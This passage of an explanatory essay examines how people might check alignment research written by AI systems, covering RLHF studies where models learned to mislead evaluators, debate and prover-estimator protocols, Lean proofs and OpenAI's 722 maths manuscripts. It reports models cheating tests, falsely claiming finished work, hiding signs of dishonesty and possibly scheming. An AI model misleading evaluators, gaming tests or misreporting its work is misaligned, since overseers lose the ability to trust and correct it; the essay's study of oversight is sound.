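All of these experiments used AI judges, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the question-answering model, they tried one stand-in based on people's ratings of similar answers and another based on general preferences among chatbot replies.

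They then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. All of them earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct:

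| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before training. In the first setting, the evaluators' verdicts were less accurate than coin tosses. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being lazy. Models trained on the correct answers instead of approval misled people far less often.

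For about two years, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* was the standard evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead people. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the training had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and that the stand-in for human approval never saw the passage. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

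The researchers repaired the setup for the version with general preferences, which had cut some material short, and reran the training with a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50. With the newer model and the cuts restored, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so the cuts don't fully explain the original result. The researchers didn't repeat the study with people or rerun the programming experiment. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of that result.

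Wen and colleagues reply in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long texts is common in training software. They withheld the passage from the stand-in to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics point out that the original paper mentioned neither feature.

The criticism seems right about ordinary training. When a model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it, training on approval can make the model more accurate. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

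For alignment proposals, though, the flawed experiment may be the closer comparison. Its judge had to rate arguments about a passage it couldn't see, and its author often couldn't have known the answer either. The company's reviewers likewise can't see how the honesty method will behave on a system that doesn't exist yet, and an AI author may not know either. Chandna and colleagues could fix their experiment by supplying the whole passage, but nobody can show reviewers how a future system will behave.

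### Undetected errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole plan of automating alignment research. They assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming, and they set aside the case where nobody finds a working method, since people would at least know they had failed. They worry that the research will look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems have noticed. Human research has such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot.

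One reason is optimisation pressure, because training on human feedback removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. The experiments with AI judges are good evidence that this can happen, and those with people are weaker evidence. Current models also sometimes try to get their work accepted when they can't do the task. On coding tasks that have no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. But impossible tasks are an extreme case, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

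*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI-written answers, found that evaluators often skimmed or matched keywords and had trouble spotting contradictions. Reviewers may skim human work just as much, and human researchers also rewrite their papers to please referees. The claim is that AI research is worse in this respect, but none of this evidence compares it directly with human research.

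AI systems may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't make and so wouldn't look for. For example, an AI system doing research might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Subtler giveaways are possible, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people miss. The idea that AI systems make such mistakes is plausible, but it is supported by examples rather than a count of what reviewers miss. The wrong solutions that fooled the mathematics judges were ordinary, which is slight evidence against the idea, although those judges were also AI systems.

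Another reason is that AI researchers' mistakes are more likely to coincide, since copies of a model share weights and training. There is little doubt about the direction of this effect, but its size in alignment research is unknown. The size matters a great deal when evaluators add up the evidence.

The volume of AI research makes it harder to check individual papers and to combine their results. More papers contain more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more of them. That pressure already exists in software, where human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a weakness, and 1,000 papers form 499,500. Even checking every pair wouldn't be enough, because three results can depend on each other when no two of them do. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin, you can't tell from one toss whether the coins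 match, but you can from both.

The last reason is that a method for aligning a superintelligence may rest on an argument that people can't follow at all. No such argument exists yet, so nobody can test this. Mathematicians' dispute over Mochizuki's proof shows that experts can get stuck for years on one step of an argument written by a human. Reviewers could reject whatever they don't understand, as Christiano suggested, but they might then reject every method that works.

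These problems would get worse if AI systems also chose how to measure progress. People currently invent most of the measures, such as performance gap recovered, and AI systems try to improve the scores. If an AI system proposed a measure with a flaw that reviewers missed, the flaw would affect every later project that used the measure, even if the project had no other mistakes.

### Adding up ten papers

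An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right about its own experiment. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the ten reassuring papers might share the assumption that an AI system is best understood as a character it learned to play in training.

Bowkis and colleagues don't quantify this effect, but it is easy to calculate. Suppose a study gives a favourable result 80 per cent of the time if the system is safe and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. One favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten independent ones have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A company that initially gave the system a 50 per cent chance of being safe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at about 1 in 1,000.

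Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an assumption shared by all ten papers is false, and that in this case each study gives a favourable result 80 per cent of the time whether or not the system is safe. If the system is safe, the chance of ten favourable results is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7 per cent, as before. If it is unsafe, the chance is

0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0215 ≈ 2.2 per cent.

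The ratio is therefore about 5 instead of 1,024, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 1 in 6. Nearly all of the 2.2 per cent comes from the case where the assumption is false.

With n favourable papers, the ratio is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 2ⁿ). Four papers bring it to 4, the next six add only about 1, and no number of papers can take it above 5, which is 1 divided by the probability that the assumption is false. So an AI system that can write a hundred papers a day on the same assumption can produce only a limited amount of evidence, although its reviewers may be more and more impressed.

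The company would do better to test the assumption. If a separate experiment cut the chance that the assumption is false from 20 to 2 per cent, the ratio for the same ten papers would rise to about 48. Using different assumptions also helps. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 20 per cent chance of being false, the ratio would be about 20.

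Both remedies require the reviewers to know what the papers have in common. Some shared features are easy to find, such as two papers using the same tool to examine a model's internal activity. Others may come from the AI researchers' shared training, or from biases common to the human reviewers. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had treated this as impossible would become unreliable at once.

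Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network of probabilities showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help. The company could also ask an AI system to choose the few most important papers, leaving fewer connections to map, but it would then have to trust the system's choice.

The ratio for the ten papers depends almost entirely on the 20 per cent chance assigned to the assumption being false. If reviewers put that chance at 1 per cent, the same results would give a ratio of about 91. Choosing between 1 and 20 per cent is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing scalable oversight methods can combine such connected judgements correctly.

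## Checking with the help of critics, debate and formal proof

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. One reason to hope these methods might work across a large capability gap is that, in computer science, a weak checker can sometimes test the claims of an author with unlimited ability.

### Two graphs and a coin

A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. An author can prove that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling. Proving that they differ is harder, because two graphs with 20 dots have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible relabellings, and the author must show that none of them works.

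In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found that a checker with little computing power can test this claim by asking questions:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its dots at random and shows the author the result.
3. The author says which graph it came from.
4. They repeat this with a new toss and a new relabelling.

If the graphs differ, the relabelled copy matches only one of them, and a capable enough author can always say which. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even a superintelligence could only guess and would be right half the time. A false claim that the graphs differ therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

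Each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 2, because an author with a true claim always answers correctly and an author with a false claim does so half the time. Raising a probability from 5 to 95 per cent takes a combined ratio of 361, so nine rounds are enough (2⁹ = 512). The ratios multiply because the coin tosses are independent and the author can't influence them.

This kind of test, called an interactive proof, needs a precisely defined question and a challenge that the author can't foresee. An author who saw the coin would pass every round, whatever the graphs were. In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by others, showed that interactive proofs exist for every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One such question is whether it's impossible to select numbers from a long list that add up to a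 given total. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every list where it is impossible.

The claim "This training will keep a stronger system honest" isn't precise enough to generate such challenges. The company's reviewers can still surprise the author, for instance by choosing at random which steps of the argument the author must expand. But repeating these surprise checks won't give them odds of a million to one unless an unsound proposal would usually fail each check.

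### One disputed claim

An AI critic can replace the coin as the source of challenges. In the simplest arrangement, the critic reads a proposal and lists its flaws for the reviewers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that such critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics sometimes invent problems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue with each other and a person decides which one wins.

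In the eighty-page proposal, the author claims that false statements fell from 20 to 2 per cent because the models became honest. A critic might object that the models only learned to recognise the test, since its questions resemble the training questions. The author replies that the rate was also 2 per cent on 500 new questions written by people who hadn't seen the training data. The critic answers that 400 of the new questions are reworded training questions, and lists the matching pairs. The author denies this, so a reviewer reads ten of the pairs, chosen at random. The critic wins if the questions in each pair mean the same thing.

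The reviewer has decided the dispute without understanding the theory. But the critic has shown only that the experiment doesn't support the claim, and the models might still be honest. If the critic had lost, the reviewer would have learned only that one objection had failed.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. If every claim in a proposal rests on ten others, and so on for five levels, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom, but a debate reaches only one of them. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can't evaluate two professionals' moves but can learn something about who is better by watching one game and counting the score. The comparison depends on the critic choosing the weakest claim at each level and on the author losing if she abandons one argument for another.

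### What debate can do in theory

To see how powerful debate could be, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time. A judge who answers questions alone can handle those in P, and one who checks an author's answer can handle those in NP. If a critic may reply, the author wins when she has a statement x₀ that H accepts whatever reply x₁ the critic gives. Longer debates extend the pattern:

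there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(question, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

If the number of statements in a debate can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play by both debaters gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE.

Their example is counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose the author says 26. She then has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is false. The critic points to a false one, and the author splits that range in the same way. After at most seven splits, she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime, and the judge can divide it by 7. For primes below a trillion, 40 splits are enough. The judge only has to check the sums and one number.

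The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, that the judge is always right about the last step, and that the question is exact. Perfect play is a strong assumption, because the critic has to know which half contains the lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest side may need exponentially many steps of computation. They designed debates that the honest side can win in polynomially many steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge.

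Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy. They base their practical hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can test for a given setting. In their small experiment, a program guessed a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels, and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about their colour, whereas debaters who use language can lie about almost anything.

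### An argument that is wrong somewhere

Sometimes the critic can tell that an argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and says that it arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest author claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The critic knows that one of them does, but has to guess which. The author then divides the chosen range into ten again. The critic has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly six times in a row, and the author doesn't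 know where the factor is either.

In this case the critic could show the judge the quick test, but an alignment argument may have no such test. A critic might have good reason to doubt that the honesty method will work on a stronger system, yet be unable to say which of 200 steps fails. The reviewers would not be able to distinguish this critic from a bad one attacking a sound proposal.

In prover-estimator debate, the author, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. At the last level, they compare the estimator's probability with a human judgement. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if she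 named its direction correctly, and loses otherwise.

In the example, the estimator is sure that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. He therefore gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing none, and gives the claim that all ten contain none a probability of 0. These estimates are consistent, and to win, the prover has to show that one of them is badly wrong. She can pick a range and say that 90 per cent is too low, and she will probably be right, but the estimator is only 10 points out. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is at most 1 point out, so a flaw that nobody can find no longer protects the author.

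Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this, on average, with effort comparable to the prover's, up to a factor that grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. The factor is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten, so each round has to contain only a few claims.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that errors change the conclusion must be at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Two of the eight must reverse to remove the majority. If every pair is equally likely to reverse, each study has a 1 in 4 chance of being in the pair that does. The conclusion can therefore be up to four times as likely to change as any one study, so ρ is 4. It is also 4 if 800 of 1,200 studies find that the drug works. If a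 single wrong step ruins an argument, ρ equals the number of steps, so an argument with 12 steps has a ρ of 12 and one with 1,200 steps has a ρ of 1,200.

The prover's guaranteed gain is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for a debate with d levels below the original question. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and about 1/21,000 when it is 12, so estimates must be precise enough to detect such a small gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust arguments that depend delicately on many imprecise judgements. This is sensible, but some sound alignment methods may have only delicate arguments in their favour. The protocol would reject these methods to avoid accepting unsound ones, a trade-off Leike recommends.

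According to a revision dated July 2026, the theory's main theorem was wrong in an earlier version because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits when judges had all the information. Some of the gain in the first study probably came from debaters quoting the passage, which wouldn't help the company's reviewers because they already have all eighty pages.

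Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. The people first chose between a true and a false statement. In the main experiment, they then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, by design. For comparison, another group heard from a single AI "consultant" arguing for one of the statements. The same study also used AI systems as judges:

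| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the right answer, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than chance. The final 9-point gap between the debate and consultant groups could also be luck, since each group had only about 100 people. A vote weighted by confidence did best, and discussing the debate in a group before the final answer did not help. The company's reviewers might therefore do better to vote separately than to argue until they agree.

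Results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was small enough to be due to chance. When three copies of that model discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer gave in to the other two more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer did. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. This is a reason for caution about automating the judging with many copies of one model.

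Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps, using programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. They paired stronger AI authors with weaker AI judges and added a critic that could agree or disagree with the author's answer, so neither model had to defend an answer it judged wrong. The judge's score, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally, was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the author alone in three of five pairings. The judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

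Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. This is a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairings. The first condition would often hold for an AI critic of an alignment proposal, but the second is harder to meet when the dispute is about a concept that the reviewers don't understand. Almost all of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing. If that carries over to alignment proposals, a company could get most of the benefit of debate from one independent critic.

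In these experiments, nobody had trained the debaters to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its answers. Training on the judge's approval alone raised accuracy to 72.6 per cent, but accuracy then fell while approval kept rising, as in earlier studies of Goodhart's law. When the same model also learned to criticise the answers, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up through much more training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on approval alone and training on correct answers.

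The stability matters more than the 2 points, because a company that can't tell when quality has peaked may train for too long. But the benefit depended on limiting each critique to at most 150 words. Without the limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is "probably the default result" unless designers restrict the debaters. The limit also stops critics from explaining complicated flaws, and the flaws in a theory of honesty might well be complicated.

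All these experiments used questions with known answers, and most of the capability gaps were modest. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared several kinds of oversight. Debate did best at a given capability gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Judges who don't know what the words mean

Carlsmith's example of untrained crowd workers judging new string theory tests how far such help can go. Irving and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which two AI systems dispute a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference. They agree that there is only one forgetful functor, that it has only one left adjoint, and that a free functor must be that left adjoint, but one of them denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who doesn't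 know what a functor is can still see that this debater is wrong.

So the crowd workers might be able to judge a dispute about a deduction. But physicists also argue about whether a theory's assumptions are reasonable and whether an approximation is good enough, and deduction alone can't settle those questions. Irving and colleagues expect their example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. The honesty theory raises another problem, because its reviewers don't know whether its central concept refers to anything. If both debaters accept a confused concept, every inference the judge checks may be valid, and the judge may not notice the confusion.

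Bowkis and colleagues identify two gaps in using such methods for overall safety assessments. Irving is a co-author, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of debate.

The first gap is that some of the smaller questions still need judgement. For example, a debate might come down to how much an experiment on a model with an implanted flaw reveals about whether the next system is scheming. Experts may disagree about that too, and it may not break down into simpler questions. Breaking a problem down still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

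The other gap is in combining the answers. A debate usually treats a claim as a deduction, which holds if each of its parts holds. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and ten reassuring papers that share an assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. A debate that examines one paper at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them and miss that they share an assumption.

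Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, because the estimator gives a joint distribution over the answers in each round, which can represent how the answers depend on each other. But ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and the work needed to produce honest estimates grows even faster than the number of combinations. The debate also won't reveal the shared assumption if neither the debaters nor the judge has noticed it.

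### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mochizuki's group is translating his theory into Lean, a language in which a checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and assumptions. Unless the program has a bug, no author, however capable, can hide a faulty step from it, and people can safely accept a proof too long for any of them to read.

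Lean doesn't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof is correct, but a reader who has ordinary subtraction in mind will draw a false conclusion from it.

Alignment offers many more chances for such misunderstandings. Suppose an AI author gives the company a Lean proof that the new training always produces an honest model. The proof has to define "honest". If it defines an honest answer as one that a careful reviewer would rate as true, a model that tells reviewers what they already believe would also count as honest. The proof also needs assumptions about how training works. If those assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything. If they are consistent but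 false of real training, the theorem is true but does not apply to the company's model.

Such a proof still helps the reviewers a lot, because they can ignore the derivation and spend their month on the definitions and assumptions. But those contain the fuzzy questions, and an author trained to win approval would benefit most from errors there.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

An AI author's work should be easiest to check in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An outside group of mathematicians advised on the release but didn't endorse the findings. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos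 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. In that report, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, some of those corrections concerned the statements and hypotheses, which people still have to check even when a computer has checked the proof.

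The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but that includes only problems that someone has found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without Lean proofs, which make up more than half of the total.

Mathematicians disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician's essay in Information Age, describes a senior colleague who found the paper on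 one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Poor writing is a reasonable cue that a stranger's proof is wrong, but it would lead an editor to reject a correct result if the author is an AI system that proves theorems better than it explains them.

The essay's author also asked ChatGPT about the manuscripts, and it called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". A verdict like this from an AI critic is of little use unless the critic identifies a faulty step that somebody can check.

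Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That would show how selective the release was, but not how many of the unchecked proofs are wrong. OpenAI says it will keep adding Lean proofs. If it starts with the easiest manuscripts, a run of successes will be weak evidence about the rest. If it instead chose 30 of the unchecked proofs at random and all of them were correct, mathematicians could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of the others are wrong.

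## Evidence from how a proposal was produced

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts don't show how many problems the model failed to solve, so Sutherland asked for the failures too. He wanted process evidence, which is evidence about how a piece of work was produced. It includes the author's record, training and motives, abandoned attempts, and any notes made along the way. Output evidence comes from examining the finished work. The five reviewers have spent most of their month on output evidence, reading the theory and rerunning the experiments.

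### Bob's alibi

Carlsmith uses the example of a murder suspect, Bob, to show how the two kinds of evidence depend on each other. Bob gives the police a detailed and consistent account of his evening. An investigator believes him partly because of the account itself and partly because she doubts he could invent such a good one. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it easily, so its details would no longer count in his favour.

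However closely the investigator studies the account, she can't work out from it alone whether Bob could have invented it. She has to know something about Bob, as Hardy thought he knew something about Ramanujan.

Motive matters as well as ability. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a manager's checks would catch an employee's honest mistakes in a program but not a bug the employee was trying to hide. Suppose 20 per cent of programs have a bug, and the checks catch 90 per cent of accidental bugs and 10 per cent of deliberate ones. A program that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of containing a bug if the employee is honest, and about 18 per cent if the bugs are deliberate. So good evidence that the employee is honest can make up for checks that would miss most deliberate bugs.

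Reviewers usually have evidence about how a human colleague produced a proposal. Carlsmith points out that researchers often have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good work, and that similar evidence about an AI system may be harder to get. The same proposal could therefore deserve less trust if it came from an AI than if it came from a human colleague. A scheming author might also deliberately distort the evidence of how the proposal was produced.

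### Yudkowsky's question to Clymer

In the online discussion about handing alignment research to AI systems, Yudkowsky questioned whether reviewers who can't assess an argument can rely on the training that produced its author. He was questioning Joshua Clymer, who had set out a plan for such a handoff in 2025. Yudkowsky's worry was "garbage in, garbage out": training on judges' verdicts produces a system that pleases those judges, so if they can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, the training won't favor good ones.

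Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He imagined that in 2020 it wanted an AI system to say honestly whether its belief in human-level AI by about 2050 was groundless and driven by social conformity. The foundation may train the system only on its own material, with nothing from Yudkowsky's institute. Whenever it holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who says that AI is even less of a risk than they thought. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could use those verdicts to train a system that tells the foundation it is mistaken. He said his own institute would face the same problem, because training would find the flaws in its judgement too.

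The example assumes the hardest case, in which the judges are wrong in the same direction every time. Judges who were right slightly more often than not would at least push the training in the right direction. But without outside evidence, the foundation couldn't tell which kind it had.

Clymer agreed that training a system to say what people want to hear would fail. In his chain of imitations, people check only the first, which does three months of a top researcher's work. Each imitation then builds and checks a successor that can work for twice as long. People never have to judge the final arguments, and no system has to judge another that is far more capable than itself. Clymer thought, for instance, that ten copies with three months each could check whether a successor was as competent as a researcher with six months.

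He later said this chain was only an illustration. He expected developers to train AI systems mostly on tasks with known answers, generated in large numbers from internet data, and then to fine-tune them for harder tasks using scalable oversight. Developers would also study how a system changes its views when it sees new evidence. If it changed them as sensibly as the most sensible people do, and wasn't badly misaligned, he would expect its conclusions after long work to be about as good as people's would be.

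This asks judges to recognise good habits of reasoning instead of correct conclusions, which is probably easier. People can watch a system revise its answers to questions that have since been settled. But the approach doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because judges who mistake conformity for good sense when they read an essay may make the same mistake when they watch a system reason.

### Small steps and compounding errors

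Going from three months of work to 32 years takes seven doublings. If each new system has a 5 per cent chance of departing unnoticed from the original researcher's standards, the chance that none of the seven does so is about 70 per cent (0.95⁷). At 1 per cent per step, the chance is 93 per cent.

Clymer accepted that errors might compound, but he expected faithful imitations to watch for them. They could, for example, create a varied population of successors that fail in different ways and notice each other's faults. He said he didn't know whether they could do this. The precaution works only to the extent that the successors' faults differ, and systems with the same training tend to share faults.

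Another commenter doubted that the steps were possible. Some calculations go no faster when many workers share them, because each stage depends on the result of the one before. Ten researchers with three months each may therefore be unable to do what one could do in six months. If they work one after another, each has to pass on everything useful in a handover. Splitting the work into very small pieces avoids this problem, but safe pieces don't always combine into a safe whole.

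Yudkowsky thought the chain would fail at the start, because a system able to imitate him would already be capable enough to be dangerous. He compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, and so on up to 140. Clymer replied that the people at the start would trust the systems at the end rather than control them, because each system had been trustworthy when it built the next. The first few systems must therefore be honest, since a dishonest one could pass its faults on to every later one.

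### Removing a warning sign without its cause

Suppose a developer's test for signs of dishonesty flags its model. The developer could train the model until the test no longer flags it, but this may only teach the model to hide the signs, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues. One commenter pointed out that the developer wouldn't know whether that had happened and so couldn't learn from the attempt. The commenter considered this nearly the whole alignment problem.

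Someone else replied that developers should use the test for validation instead of training. They would discard the flagged model, train a new one by a different method and run the test again. Machine-learning researchers routinely fit models to one set of data and choose between them using another, because choosing between models optimizes for a measure much less strongly than fitting them to it does.

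Suppose half of the available training methods produce honest models, and the test flags 90 per cent of dishonest models and 5 per cent of honest ones. If developers keep only the models that pass, about 90 per cent of those they keep will be honest. If they instead train every model until it passes, and this changes nothing except the signs the test detects, only 50 per cent will be honest.

The commenter who proposed this also suggested that random search over training methods wouldn't weaken the test, however many models failed it. This is true if each new method is an independent try, because the first model to pass then has the same 90 per cent chance of being honest whether it follows one failure or a thousand. Reviewers can't rely on that figure when an author redrafts the same unsound idea until it passes. In practice, developers are somewhere between these two cases, because they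 choose each new method partly by what went wrong with the last.

A sceptic in the discussion pointed out that the outcome also depends on how many of the models that escape detection are safe, which nobody knows. If 1 method in 100 produces an honest model, developers using the same test end up with an honest model about 9 per cent of the time. Validation is clearly better than training against the test, but developers can't use it to find out which of these situations they are in.

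### Training on an easier task

Clymer's plan depends on skills carrying over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues describe the difficulty by distinguishing the true task, what developers want the system to do, from the training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

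Skill at predicting test results might well carry over to designing experiments. Both tasks are about how models behave, and a system that predicts the results accurately may have learned what drives that behaviour. But it has only learned about behaviour in those tests. If the tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the system can predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss it.

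A system that understands what makes models dishonest and one that understands only what makes models test as dishonest may get equally high scores on the proxy. The score then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, as with the honest and dishonest reporters in the SmartVault. Developers also can't tell which system they have by looking at the experiments it designs. If they could reliably tell good designs from bad ones, they could have trained it on the true task.

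Bowkis and colleagues argue that models became good at fuzzy tasks such as writing because people can judge writing well, so developers could train them on reliable feedback. That success doesn't show that skills transfer to tasks on which human feedback is systematically wrong.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a system on the first level and see whether it does well on the second. Success is some evidence that a system trained on the second level would do well on the third. Scientists often rely on this kind of extrapolation. The extrapolation is weakest if third-level problems differ in kind from the others, as they may if people can't check them because they require a different sort of reasoning.

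Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to do better: a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will transfer, and a better way to judge the true task. In the meantime, they suggest rehearsals in which non-experts judge work in a field where experts know the answers, or AI systems attempt research that people have finished but that is too recent for the systems to have learned about.

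### What AI researchers have produced

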